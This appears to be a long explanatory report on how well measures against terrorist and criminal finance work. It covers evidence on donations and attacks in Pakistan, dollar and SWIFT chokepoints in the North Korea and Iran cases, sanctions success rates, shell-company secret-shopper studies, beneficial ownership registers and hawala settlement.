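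Limodio estimated *b* at 0.0048 (standard error 0.0009), an increase of about half a percentage point. This is large because the average chance of an attack in a given city in a given month was only 0.75%. About 13 of the 1,750 cities suffered an attack in an average month, and a silver price one standard deviation above average added about seven more in each of the two months.

Limodio also reports a 2% rise in the number of attacks, which seems much smaller. That figure is based on the logarithm of the number of attacks plus 0.01, which greatly exaggerates the difference between no attacks and one, so it can't be read as an ordinary percentage. The abstract of another version of the paper, *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment and Attacks*, gives an elasticity of 0.25, meaning that 10% more funding would lead to 2.5% more attacks, but this has the same problem if it comes from the same logarithms.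 Nobody knows how much of the extra charity reached armed groups either, so we can't use the study to estimate how many attacks a seizure of a given size would prevent.

Several checks support the view that money caused the rise. Sunni groups, which stood to gain from the donations, accounted for about two thirds of the rise. The effect was several times larger in areas where more charities dealt in cash. Attacks did not rise around Eid al-Adha, when Muslims also give to charity but the amount does not depend on the price of silver.

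The rise consisted mainly of bombings and armed assaults, which cost more than kidnappings or stabbings. The chance of these expensive attacks rose by about 60% relative to its average. The estimated increase for other attacks was about 40%, but it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Money also had more effect where recruits were available. Limodio trained an algorithm to find recruitment messages among more than four million posts written between 2003 and 2012 on six Pakistani forums sympathetic to jihadists. Extra donations did not lead to more recruitment messages. But when silver was expensive, attacks were about a fifth more likely if recruitment was one standard deviation above average than if it was average. This suggests the groups already had willing recruits but were short of money to use them.

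A group that could freely store money and move it between cities would have no reason to attack just where and when donations arrived. Limodio concludes that local units are short of cash and can't easily get it from elsewhere. This is encouraging for financial controls, since anything that makes money harder to move should make these shortages worse.

Limodio's study is the strongest evidence that money affects the number of attacks, but it does not test a financial control. The whole effect came from years when silver was in the top third of its price range, and attacks did not fall when silver was cheap. So the study showed that a windfall leads to more attacks, but not that taking money away leads to fewer. Limodio also warns that the findings are specific to Pakistan. They may not apply to a European cell living on its members' wages.

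### Has following the money failed?

Peter Neumann, a professor of security studies at King's College London, made the best-known case against the policy in 2017. Neumann argued that the war on terrorist financing had failed, because there were more terrorist groups than ever, with more money, and no evidence that financial measures had ever thwarted a terrorist campaign. Banks can't find terrorists whose names they don't know, and much of the money never enters a bank. Banks had also closed the accounts of refugees and charities to avoid risk. Neumann wanted governments to rely less on finance ministries and more on soldiers, police and diplomats. The following year, Neumann spoke on the subject to 80 ministers at a summit in Paris (*Beyond Banking*, Neumann 2018).

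Levitt and Bauer (2017) replied in *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism?* that financial tools were only meant to be part of a broader strategy. Both had worked on terrorist financing at the US Treasury. They argued that adding up frozen assets understates the effect of sanctions, which also deter rich donors and push groups into slower, riskier ways of moving money. Other former officials pointed out that groups have to recruit and train fighters, buy weapons and bribe officials, which costs far more than an attack.

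Limodio's results, published five years later, support the critics' view that money matters. Levitt and Bauer had quoted al-Qaeda's finance chief complaining in 2007 that hundreds of volunteers for suicide attacks in Afghanistan couldn't find the money to equip themselves. He was appealing for donations and so had reason to exaggerate, but his complaint matches Limodio's finding that groups in Pakistan had recruits but lacked cash.

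This weakens Neumann's argument less than it may seem to. He supported bombing Islamic State's oil facilities and cash, so he plainly thought that taking a group's money could weaken it. He objected to doing so through banks, and the figures on Islamic State support him. They also support him on cheap attacks, although he overstated the evidence by writing that over 90% of Oftedal's cells were "self-funded", when only about half were entirely so.

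His broadest claim, that terrorists' growing wealth shows the policy failed, is weaker. Islamic State got rich by conquering territory, and other groups might have had even more money without the controls.

The strongest evidence for the controls may be what happened to al-Qaeda after 2001. Roth and colleagues reported in 2004 that its budget had fallen significantly. But they attributed much of the fall to al-Qaeda's own attacks in Saudi Arabia in 2003, which put off donors and persuaded the Saudi government to act. Al-Qaeda's expenses had also fallen, because it no longer had to support a Taliban government. It could still find money for attacks.

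Levitt and Bauer's other main argument was that financial records help to find terrorists. Roth and colleagues agreed. They judged it "essentially impossible" to cut off al-Qaeda's money completely, but found that tracking the money was a very effective way to locate its members and disrupt plots. In one of Levitt and Bauer's examples, payments between a suspected al-Qaeda member and an unknown person in South-East Asia led American investigators in 2003 to Riduan Isamuddin, the suspected mastermind of the 2002 Bali bombings. In a later one, financial data from private firms helped the US military choose which parts of Islamic State's finances to target.

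Another of their examples is less well supported. They wrote that British authorities helped to stop a 2006 plot to blow up airliners by tracking money, disguised as earthquake relief, that a charity had sent to the plotters. According to Oftedal, an official inquiry into the charity could neither prove nor disprove that it had funded terrorism.

Neumann replied that his critics had offered anecdotes but no systematic data. He was right, and nobody seems to have counted how often financial records stop an attack. But he also quoted a former head of a Western intelligence agency who thought such records could be valuable, especially after an attack, and that their value had little to do with screening millions of payments for unusual activity.

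Roth and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction. Banks had tried and failed to work out what a terrorist cell's finances typically look like. They were most useful when the government already had a suspect's name and needed accurate information about that customer quickly. This is a good argument for identity checks and record-keeping, but it does little to justify the cost of monitoring everyone's transactions for signs of terrorism.

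## When have financial chokepoints worked?

Financial controls have worked best where money had to pass through a few banks that needed access to a payment network. Pressure on such banks cut Iran's oil income and stopped card payments to some of the largest online sellers of counterfeit pills. It has been much less reliable at making governments change their policies.

A chokepoint is an intermediary that many transactions must pass through and that few others can replace. The most important ones are the American banks that settle payments in dollars.

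### How a dollar payment reaches New York

Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Korean manufacturer $1 million. Dollars ultimately settle at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, where neither company's bank has an account. Each bank instead keeps dollars at a large American bank, known as its correspondent bank. The payment usually goes like this:

1. The importer's bank in Istanbul takes the money from the importer's account.
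2. It sends an instruction to its correspondent in New York, normally over SWIFT, a Belgian network that carries messages between banks but doesn't hold or move money.
3. The New York bank deducts $1 million from the Istanbul bank's account.
4. If the Korean bank also has an account there, the New York bank simply adds $1 million to it. Otherwise it pays the Korean bank's own correspondent through an American settlement system.
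5. The Korean bank credits the manufacturer.

The companies and their banks are all outside the United States, but an American bank handles the money at steps 3 and 4. It must block the payment if either company is on a US sanctions list. The US government can therefore shut a company out of trade between Turkey and Korea without asking either country. Some dollar payments settle in other centres such as Hong Kong, but the banks that handle them need access to New York's banks for the rest of their business and are careful not to offend American regulators.

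Secondary sanctions extend this power to payments that never touch the United States. Foreigners who deal with a target risk losing access to the American market. GAO's *U.S. and International Sanctions Have Adversely Affected the Iranian Economy* (2013) describes a 2010 law that set the precedent by letting the Treasury order American banks to close the correspondent accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly did significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks.

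The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article of that name. They argued that global networks tend to develop a few large hubs, because everyone wants to connect where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The two uses can conflict, because a target cut off from a network no longer leaves records there.

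### North Korea and a small bank in Macau

In September 2005 the US Treasury named the Macau bank Banco Delta Asia a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to bar it from correspondent accounts in the United States. It accused the bank of helping North Korean companies launder money and circulate counterfeit dollars. Customers withdrew more than $130 million in a single trading day, according to the South China Morning Post's *The man who forced Pyongyang back to the table*. The Macau authorities took over the bank and froze about $25 million in 52 accounts linked to North Korea.

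Other banks became alarmed, and by April 2006 at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with North Korea, according to *North Korea and Banco Delta Asia*, a briefing from NCNK, an American group that favours engagement with the country. The ban was only a proposal until March 2007, when the Treasury issued the final rule, according to its *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia*.

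Banco Delta Asia had earned little from the North Korean business that ruined it. Its chairman, Stanley Au, put North Korea's share of the bank's revenue at about 7% in *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd* (2007). *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea* reports that the bank bought 9.2 tonnes of North Korean gold over three years for resale at a commission of $1.50 an ounce. That works out to about $440,000 in commission, on sales that raised $120 million for North Korea.

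Nobody has measured what North Korea lost. A participant in the American campaign argued in the Heritage Foundation's *The Impact of U.S. Policy on North Korean Illicit Activities* that banks around the world refusing to deal with the country mattered far more than the $25 million. This is plausible because gold alone had been bringing in about $40 million a year through one small bank.

The political results were poor. The freeze gave American negotiators something to trade, but the agreement they got for it didn't last. North Korea walked out of talks on its nuclear programme and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. In February 2007 it agreed to first steps towards disarmament, on the understanding that it would get its money back. But no commercial bank would take the money from Banco Delta Asia, even though the State Department now wanted the transfer. In June the Federal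 Reserve Bank of New York had to accept it and pass it on through Russia. North Korea shut down its main reactor the next month, but tested another weapon in 2009.

It is also unclear how guilty the bank was. Au pointed out that a review by the accountants Ernst & Young had not found any money laundering. The Treasury withdrew its finding against the bank in 2020.

### Iran's oil money

Iran had much more to lose, because its government depended on selling oil to foreign customers who paid through banks. At the end of 2011 the United States passed a law threatening financial sanctions against anyone who settled oil trades with Iran's central bank. Countries could win an exemption by buying significantly less Iranian oil. In March 2012 the European Union banned financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT, which is subject to EU law, cut them off. The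 EU also stopped buying Iranian crude.

Insurance became another chokepoint. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, European insurers took an EU ban on reinsurance to mean they couldn't cover any refinery that processed Iranian oil. This mainly affected refiners in South Korea and India, which relied on European insurance.

Iran's oil sales fell from 2.4 million barrels a day to 1.5 million in 2012, according to Rhodium Group's *Iran sanctions the year in review*, and to around 1 million by October 2013, according to the oil-industry newsletter MEES (2013). GAO found that Iran's oil export revenue fell by 18% between 2010 and 2012, while that of comparable countries rose by 50%. This left Iran's revenue about 45% lower than if it had grown as fast as theirs. Iran tried barter and new trading partners, but these did not make up for the lost sales.

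The damage to the whole economy is less certain. Iran's statisticians reported that the economy shrank by 5.4% in the year to March 2013, while the IMF's figure for 2012 was 1.9%. Economic mismanagement was partly to blame.

It is impossible to say how much of this was due to SWIFT. An economist quoted in Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Crippling Sanctions* thought losing SWIFT might have hurt Iran's foreign business more than many other sanctions did. But so many measures took effect in the same few months that GAO mostly didn't try to separate their effects. Europe's refusal to buy the oil would have cut sales even if every Iranian bank had stayed connected to SWIFT.

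In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. This is probably the best example of financial pressure helping to change a country's policy, though the United States also made a large concession by accepting that Iran could enrich some uranium.

The next round of sanctions reduced Iranians' incomes more but achieved less. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iranians' average real income fell by about 14% in two years, more than twice as fast as in 2012–2015. Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreed limit of 3.67%. The most likely explanation is that Iran had little reason to make concessions to a government that had just abandoned a deal with it.

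### Card payments for spam

The best-measured chokepoint targeted sellers of counterfeit medicines, watches and software who advertised by spam email. These sellers wanted customers in rich countries to pay by card. To accept cards, a seller needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects the money from the customer's bank through Visa or Mastercard.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the weakest point in the spam business. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites and worked out which sales organisations were behind them. They bought more than 100 products and obtained transaction details for 76 of the purchases. Only 13 banks had handled these payments, and three of them served the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam.

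That figure is a share of spam volume, though it is often repeated as a share of sales. The researchers didn't know how much each site sold. They also assumed that every site selling a given brand used the same bank, and their purchases almost always confirmed this.

Banks were not the only concentrated part of the business. They stood out because they were so hard to replace.

| What the seller needs | Largest supplier's share of spam-advertised sites | Replacing it |
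|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | From about $30 a month, with thousands of suppliers |
| Acquiring bank | Over 60% | At least five days, with the payment processor holding back some of the money |

Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared. This suggested that few banks were willing to take such customers, though nobody had yet tried to drive the sellers out.

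The follow-up study, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), examined what happened when companies tried to stop sellers who copied their products from taking card payments. The companies made test purchases to identify the sellers' banks, then complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the accounts. The researchers combined records of these complaints with two years of their own purchases. They found that occasional complaints only made sellers switch banks, whereas quick and persistent ones could leave sellers unable to take cards for long periods. Sellers responded by trying to screen out test purchases.

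Some gave up, including GlavMed, one of the largest pharmacy programmes, which stopped taking new orders in June 2012 because it could not process payments. The effort succeeded in denying sellers money, and it needed only a few investigators with credit cards. But neither study measured whether people bought fewer counterfeit pills overall.

### Why banks comply

Banks that break these rules risk large fines. In 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion over violations of sanctions on Iran and other countries. In October 2026 the US Treasury penalised Bank of America $1.21 billion. The bank admitted wilfully breaking the law, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, and had not properly checked the foreign banks for which it held correspondent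 accounts.

*US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026) reports that the Treasury has imposed only two larger penalties. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance settled for about $4 billion in 2023 and TD Bank for about $3 billion in 2024, counting payments to several agencies.

These sums are less of a deterrent than they seem. Bank of America earned about $27 billion in 2024, so its penalty came to roughly two weeks' profit. The bank also kept its access to dollars, which regulators would hesitate to take from a bank whose collapse could cause a financial crisis.

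A small foreign bank is much more vulnerable, because losing its correspondent accounts could destroy it. This may explain why banks across Asia dropped North Korea within months, while some of the largest American banks neglected their controls for years. A chokepoint seems to work better when the government threatens the banks that depend on it than when it has to punish the banks that run it.

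### What a FATF listing does to a country

A country can also lose business with foreign banks because the FATF has put it on the grey list for increased monitoring, even though the list doesn't prohibit any transactions. The FATF asks for tougher treatment only of countries on its separate blacklist, which in October 2026 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

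The political scientist Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks enforce the grey list anyway. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she explained that regulators expect banks to check risky customers more closely, but there is no agreed way to measure a country's risk. The list gives banks a simple answer they can defend. Payments to listed countries become slower and more expensive, so local banks press their own governments to comply.

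Researchers disagree about how much FATF listing reduces the money flowing into a country's banks. Morse estimated a reduction of 15–16%, but missing data left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in the analysis. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) added the others back and found that the effect disappeared. This required dropping Morse's controls for other economic conditions, so that result isn't conclusive either.

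*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. It used machine learning to choose which of dozens of other possible influences on capital flows to control for. It found that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Both inflows and GDP were quarterly, so a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter. Inflows tended to recover after the initial drop.

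The newest estimate is much lower. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. They tried to separate the effect of the announcement from what banks had already done in anticipation, which probably explains part of why their estimate is lower. Their method is better suited to showing that the listing itself caused the fall, so a modest effect seems most likely.

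Listing has a clearer effect on laws. Morse found that almost every listed country had a strong law against terrorist financing within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Passing such a law helps a country get off the list, so Morse's finding is evidence that the pressure works on legislators. It doesn't show that less dirty money moves, and Lagarda and Verastegui warn against reading their own results that way.

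The economic harm can continue after a country comes off the list. Inflows recovered by only 40–70%, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Morse noted that for a time no foreign bank had been willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru, although listing was only one of several reasons why banks were withdrawing from small, poor countries.

### How often sanctions change policy

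The best-known estimate is that economic sanctions succeed about a third of the time. It comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, whose 2007 edition counted 34% of 204 cases as at least partial successes. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product was at least 9. A case in which the target partly gave in (3) and sanctions contributed substantially (3) would just qualify.

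In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases, and accepted only five of those successes. He argued that force had settled 18 of the other 35, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes and that three were impossible to judge. This reduced the success rate from about 35% to 4%.

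Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides were asking different questions, as Kimberly Elliott, a member of Hufbauer's team, pointed out in reply. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace military force, while Hufbauer's team asked whether they had helped, possibly alongside force. Pape's standard is right for a government hoping to avoid a war, but too strict for judging sanctions as one tool among several.

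Later datasets are larger but haven't settled the matter. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) collected 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that countries never carried out. Including threats matters because a government that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin, so a list of only imposed sanctions is left with the more stubborn targets. In the Global Sanctions Data Base (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020), the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

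Sanctions can take a great deal of money from a government without changing its behaviour, so none of these rates measures resource denial. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, judged that UN sanctions had changed the target's behaviour in about 10% of cases and constrained what the target could do in slightly more than a quarter. Constraining a target is easier because it doesn't require the target's agreement.

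### What makes a chokepoint work

A chokepoint works only if the intermediaries refuse to serve the target. Suppose a bank gets a share *s* of its revenue from the target, and will lose all its revenue with probability *p* if it keeps the target as a customer. It keeps 1 − *s* of its revenue if it drops the target, and can expect to keep 1 − *p* if it doesn't. So it should drop the target if *p* is greater than *s*. For Banco Delta Asia, *s* was about 7%, so a risk of losing access to dollars any higher than that would have been reason enough to stop.

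The threat of losing access to the US financial system fails against a bank with little left to lose. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun for dealing with Iran. The bank went on handling Iranian payments for years because it had already suffered the punishment.

A chokepoint also needs to have few intermediaries, because the target has to find only one that is willing. If each bank has a 95% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is 86% with three banks but only 0.6% with a hundred. In practice banks watch each other, and a well-publicised penalty can frighten many of them at once. Having many banks is therefore less of a problem for governments than this calculation suggests, but only if the banks all fear the same regulator.

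Finally, the service that is cut off must be expensive or slow to replace. A spam seller who needs five days to replace a bank account can take payments 96% of the time if each account lasts 120 days. If investigators get each account closed after five days, this falls to 50%. Web hosting was a poor chokepoint for spam because a seller could replace a server almost immediately. Cryptocurrency exchanges and the makers of advanced chips are more promising chokepoints because there are fewer of them and they are harder to replace.

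A financial chokepoint works only if the intermediary can recognise the target. Investigators could find a spam seller's bank by buying something from the seller, but there is no similar way to find the account of a terrorist who is living on a salary.

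## How do shell companies defeat identity checks?

A shell company is a registered company with no real business, used to hold assets or accounts. Many are legitimate, such as those that hold shares in other firms. But a bank can recognise a customer only by the names it receives, and a shell company lets the customer give someone else's. This works because one company can own another, and because the firms that set up shell companies often don't ask for proper identification.

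### Three companies and a false owner

Suppose the dealer from the first section uses three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to open a bank account without appearing in the bank's records.

1. Alder, a company in the bank's own country, applies for the account. The bank checks its registration and its director's passport, and learns that Birch owns all its shares.
2. Birch is on a Caribbean island. Its papers are in order and show that Cedar owns it.
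3. Cedar is in a place where the authorities don't record who owns companies. Its director signs a statement that a Ms Jones is the owner, and the bank checks her passport, which is genuine.

Ms Jones is a straw owner, who lends her name but has no real say over the company. The directors may be nominees, who hold the post on paper but follow someone else's instructions. The bank now has three sets of genuine company documents and one false statement, which the documents don't contradict. A detective who suspected Ms Jones would have to ask for help in three countries and might still get no further than Cedar.

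Punishing the people named on the paperwork may achieve little. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* describes the GT Group, which formed companies in New Zealand that launderers used to launder the Sinaloa Cartel's money. A New Zealand court convicted a woman named Lu Zhang on 74 counts of giving a false address, but soon released her because she clearly knew nothing about any other crimes. Everything else the group had done was legal in New Zealand.

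### Emails to the firms that sell companies

The GT Group was a company service provider, a firm that registers companies for customers and may also supply an address and directors. FATF standards require such firms to identify their customers, as banks must. The three political scientists posed as customers to test whether providers comply. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports results for 1,639 providers in 176 countries.

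Between March 2011 and July 2012, the researchers emailed providers while posing as consultants in eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, mentioned tax, limited liability and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the provider needed. They wrote 33 versions of the email so that providers who compared them wouldn't become suspicious. Wanting confidentiality doesn't break any rule, but a provider that follows the FATF standard has to ask for a certified copy of a photo identity document.

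They counted 2,280 outcomes, although their breakdown by type of email covers only 2,161. There was no reply to 1,070 emails, and 230 replies refused the business. In the other 980 cases the provider was willing to help:

- 41% asked for certified photo identification, as the standard requires.
- 39% asked for photo identification but didn't need it certified.
- 21% didn't ask for any photo identification.

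If we count refusals as replies, 48% of replies fell short of the standard. BYU News' *No ID needed to form a shell company, study finds* also reports that nearly half of providers were lax. The providers that didn't reply were probably not refusing on principle, because fewer than 5% of them answered when the researchers later asked whether they were still in business, without mentioning tax or confidentiality.

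The lax providers were in surprising places. The table shows the responses to the 1,057 emails that made the request without mentioning any rules. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries.

| Response | OECD countries | Tax havens | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 45% | 35% | 51% |
| Refused the business | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 14% | 40% | 10% |
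| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| Asked for no photo ID | 14% | 4% | 8% |

Among company-formation providers willing to help, 67% in tax havens asked for certified identification, compared with 33% in OECD countries and 27% in developing countries. It would take an average of 25 emails to find a provider in a tax haven that wanted no photo identification, but only about seven in an OECD country. Company formation is a poor point at which to stop criminals, because many firms sell the same cheap product and a criminal needs to find only one that is careless.

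The researchers had expected tax havens to do better. Havens depend heavily on selling companies and have little international power, so a FATF blacklisting could ruin them, but it would do much less harm to a large, rich country. In a follow-up survey, about 70% of providers didn't know about the international standards, but awareness was higher in the havens.

The researchers chose at random which emails would mention the FATF standard, either alone, with a warning of legal penalties, or with an appeal to the provider's wish to do the right thing. None of the three versions made providers more likely overall to ask for certified identification. In tax havens, the warning about penalties reduced the share of providers that asked for it from 40% to 24%. More of those emails went unanswered, perhaps because providers are wary of a customer who mentions the penalties and still wants to stay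 anonymous.

Allred and colleagues also compared providers' behaviour with their countries' FATF grades. The grades for customer checks by banks and by other businesses didn't predict what providers did. The grade for transparency of company ownership did, but it explained less than 4% of the variation.

The researchers stopped before buying anything, but it seems unlikely that providers would have become stricter later. In an earlier study, Sharman pursued 45 enquiries to the last step and bought three companies, and no provider changed its requirements. The researchers found many of the providers through internet searches, and less visible firms may be less strict. The emails are more than a decade old, and Britain and the EU introduced new transparency rules in 2015, so the rates could be quite different now.

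### Do banks catch what the providers miss?

An anonymous company is much more useful with a bank account, so banks get a second chance to find the owner. Under FATF standards, banks should take a "risk-based approach", checking risky customers more closely than ordinary ones.

The provider experiment had included customers whose profiles should have raised "red flags", as one of the researchers explains in *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog). In *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the same researchers varied how risky the customer looked to banks. They set up real shell companies and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies suggested a high risk of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless.

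The banks were about as likely to reply to a risky company and offer it service as they were for a harmless one, and about as likely to identify its owners properly. Offering the bank more money also made little difference.

The study described in ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) found that banks treated risky and harmless companies alike. The article presents this as evidence that banks turn a blind eye to risky customers. The finding does show that the risk-based approach wasn't working, but not necessarily that banks were careless, since a bank that demanded full documents from everyone would also treat both kinds of company alike.

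It also limits the argument in the previous section that a bank will drop a customer when the risk of punishment outweighs the revenue. The researchers think banks may disregard both risk and reward out of habit, because staff follow the same procedure for every customer. If so, threats of punishment probably work best once a regulator has named the customer or country to avoid, as with North Korea, and do less to help a bank notice an unknown criminal behind Alder, Birch and Cedar.

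### The American register comes and goes

Governments can tackle the problem more directly with a beneficial ownership register, a database in which companies must record who ultimately owns or controls them. Cedar would then have to name the dealer or lie to the government.

The United States tried this only briefly. The Corporate Transparency Act became law over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Reporting began on 1 January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). They had to give FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, the names of their beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has "substantial control" over it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for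 US firms* (2026). The control test matters because five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold.

In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed.

Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report their owners, but only the foreign ones. This leaves a large gap, because a company formed in Delaware counts as American and is exempt, even if its owner is a foreign criminal. Cedar, for example, would have nothing to report if it were a Delaware company.

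The exemption covers about 99% of the entities that previously had to report, according to GAO's *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes*. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, puts the share at 99.9%. Out of 30 million companies, 300,000 would still have to report under the first figure and 30,000 under the second.

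Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified the change by saying that reporting burdened "millions of law-abiding business owners" and that ending it would not compromise national security. His first point has some force, because honest companies did most of the work, while criminals have the strongest reason to file false names. Privacy is another argument for the change, since a central database of millions of people's personal details could leak, and deleting the records removes that risk.

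But even a false filing gives investigators a person to question and, if they can prove the lie, an offence to charge. Randall reports that financial advisers can now find out less about their clients. GAO points out that companies applying for federal contracts and grants don't have to name their beneficial owners either, which leaves hundreds of billions of dollars vulnerable to fraud. GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to deal with the exemption's risks, but the Treasury had not done so by October 2026.

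We can't learn much from the register about whether such databases reduce crime, because American companies had to report to it for less than 15 months. Cohn (2026), in *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*, reports that FinCEN also limited federal agencies' access to the data while lawsuits and rule changes were under way. The register may have failed to help many investigators because few of them could use it.

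American companies had been exempt for a year when the FATF's assessors arrived, which probably helps explain why the country's low rating for ownership transparency hadn't improved since 2016. The FATF's grades were poor predictors of how providers behaved in the email experiment, but the low American rating roughly matches the experiment's results, since providers in rich countries were among the laxest.

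Progress has also stalled outside the federal government. Politicians promised swift reforms after journalists published the Pandora Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, in 2021. In *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth*, Medina (2026) reports that these reforms have fallen short in New York and elsewhere.

### What registers have done in Europe

Some evidence from Europe suggests that registers help investigators, though it comes from journalism rather than police statistics. A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their ownership registers to the public. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Public Beneficial Ownership* reports that journalists used such registers in an investigation called OpenLux to find hidden Luxembourg companies belonging to Italian mafia figures. So at least some criminals appear under names that investigators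 can recognise, even in public registers. But we can't tell from one successful investigation how often this happens, or whether the mafia lost any money as a result.

On 22 November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that let any member of the public see company ownership data. It held that the intrusion on people's rights was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate to the aim (EU Court of Justice, *Anti-money-laundering directive*, 2022). *Dark screen for transparency* (Maggiore and Brillaud, 2022) reported nine days later that public access was disappearing rapidly across Europe.

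The ruling concerned access by the general public, so it left the registers in place and police could still use them. But it made it harder for journalists to repeat an investigation like OpenLux. It may also have made the data less reliable, because outsiders searching a register sometimes notice false entries that officials missed.

False entries are a problem for every register, open or closed. If officials accept whatever a company files, they will record Ms Jones as the owner of Cedar. Checking her passport again wouldn't help, because she is who she claims to be. Someone would have to ask how she came to own a company with $300,000 in the bank.

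## How does hawala move value outside the banks?

Hawala brokers pay out money on each other's behalf and settle their debts later, so a customer can send money abroad without any matching payment crossing a border. This avoids much of the scrutiny that a drug dealer faces when using a shell company, which still needs a bank account where the bank can see the payments. Most hawala users are migrants supporting their families, but the same method works for drug cash.

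### A thousand dollars from Dubai to Karachi

Suppose a building worker in Dubai wants to send $1,000 to family in Karachi. Leaving out fees, it works like this:

1. The worker gives a broker in Dubai $1,000 in cash.
2. The broker messages a partner in Karachi, who pays the family the same amount in rupees that day. The Dubai broker now owes the Karachi broker $1,000.
3. Later that week, a shopkeeper in Karachi has to pay an $800 bill in Dubai. The shopkeeper gives the Karachi broker the rupees, and the Dubai broker pays the bill.
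4. The two debts mostly cancel out, and the Dubai broker owes $200.

The brokers have delivered $1,800 and need to move only $200. They can send it by courier, by bank transfer or as goods, or hide it in an invoice. If the Karachi broker sells the Dubai broker $500 worth of cloth and charges $700 for it, the extra $200 settles the debt. A bank or customs officer sees a trader paying for cloth, and would have to know what the cloth was worth to notice anything odd.

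FATF's *The Role of Hawala and Other Similar Service Providers in Money Laundering* (2013) surveyed 33 countries about these methods. About 80% of those that answered the question said that netting debts was the usual way to settle, and 68% reported settlement through goods or by paying each other's bills. Debts don't always cancel, because migrants' money flows mostly in one direction. Brokers then bring in partners in third countries or send the balance through a bank. In Sweden, for example, they typically added up a month of small transfers and sent the difference abroad in one payment.

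Banks see some hawala money, but not the names of the people sending and receiving it. Banks can still learn to recognise a broker's account. After FinCEN told American banks in 2010 what to look for, the number of suspicious activity reports mentioning informal transfer systems rose by over 500%. Nobody worked out how many of those reports involved real hawala brokers. FinCEN had also asked banks to use the term in their reports, so part of the increase may be a change in wording.

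### Why the brokers don't steal the money

The worker in Dubai has no contract that a court in Karachi would enforce. FATF found that customers rely instead on a broker's reputation, which a broker quickly loses by failing to deliver the money.

Figures from Somali remittance companies, which grew out of hawala, show why agents profit more from honesty than from theft. Lindley (2005) reports in *Somalia Country Study* that the largest company, Dahabshiil, charged 5% on small transfers and that agents usually kept 30% of the fee. An agent therefore earned about $3 for handling $200. An agent who stole the $200 would gain about what 67 honest transfers of that size earn, which a busy agent might handle in a few days, and could lose the business.

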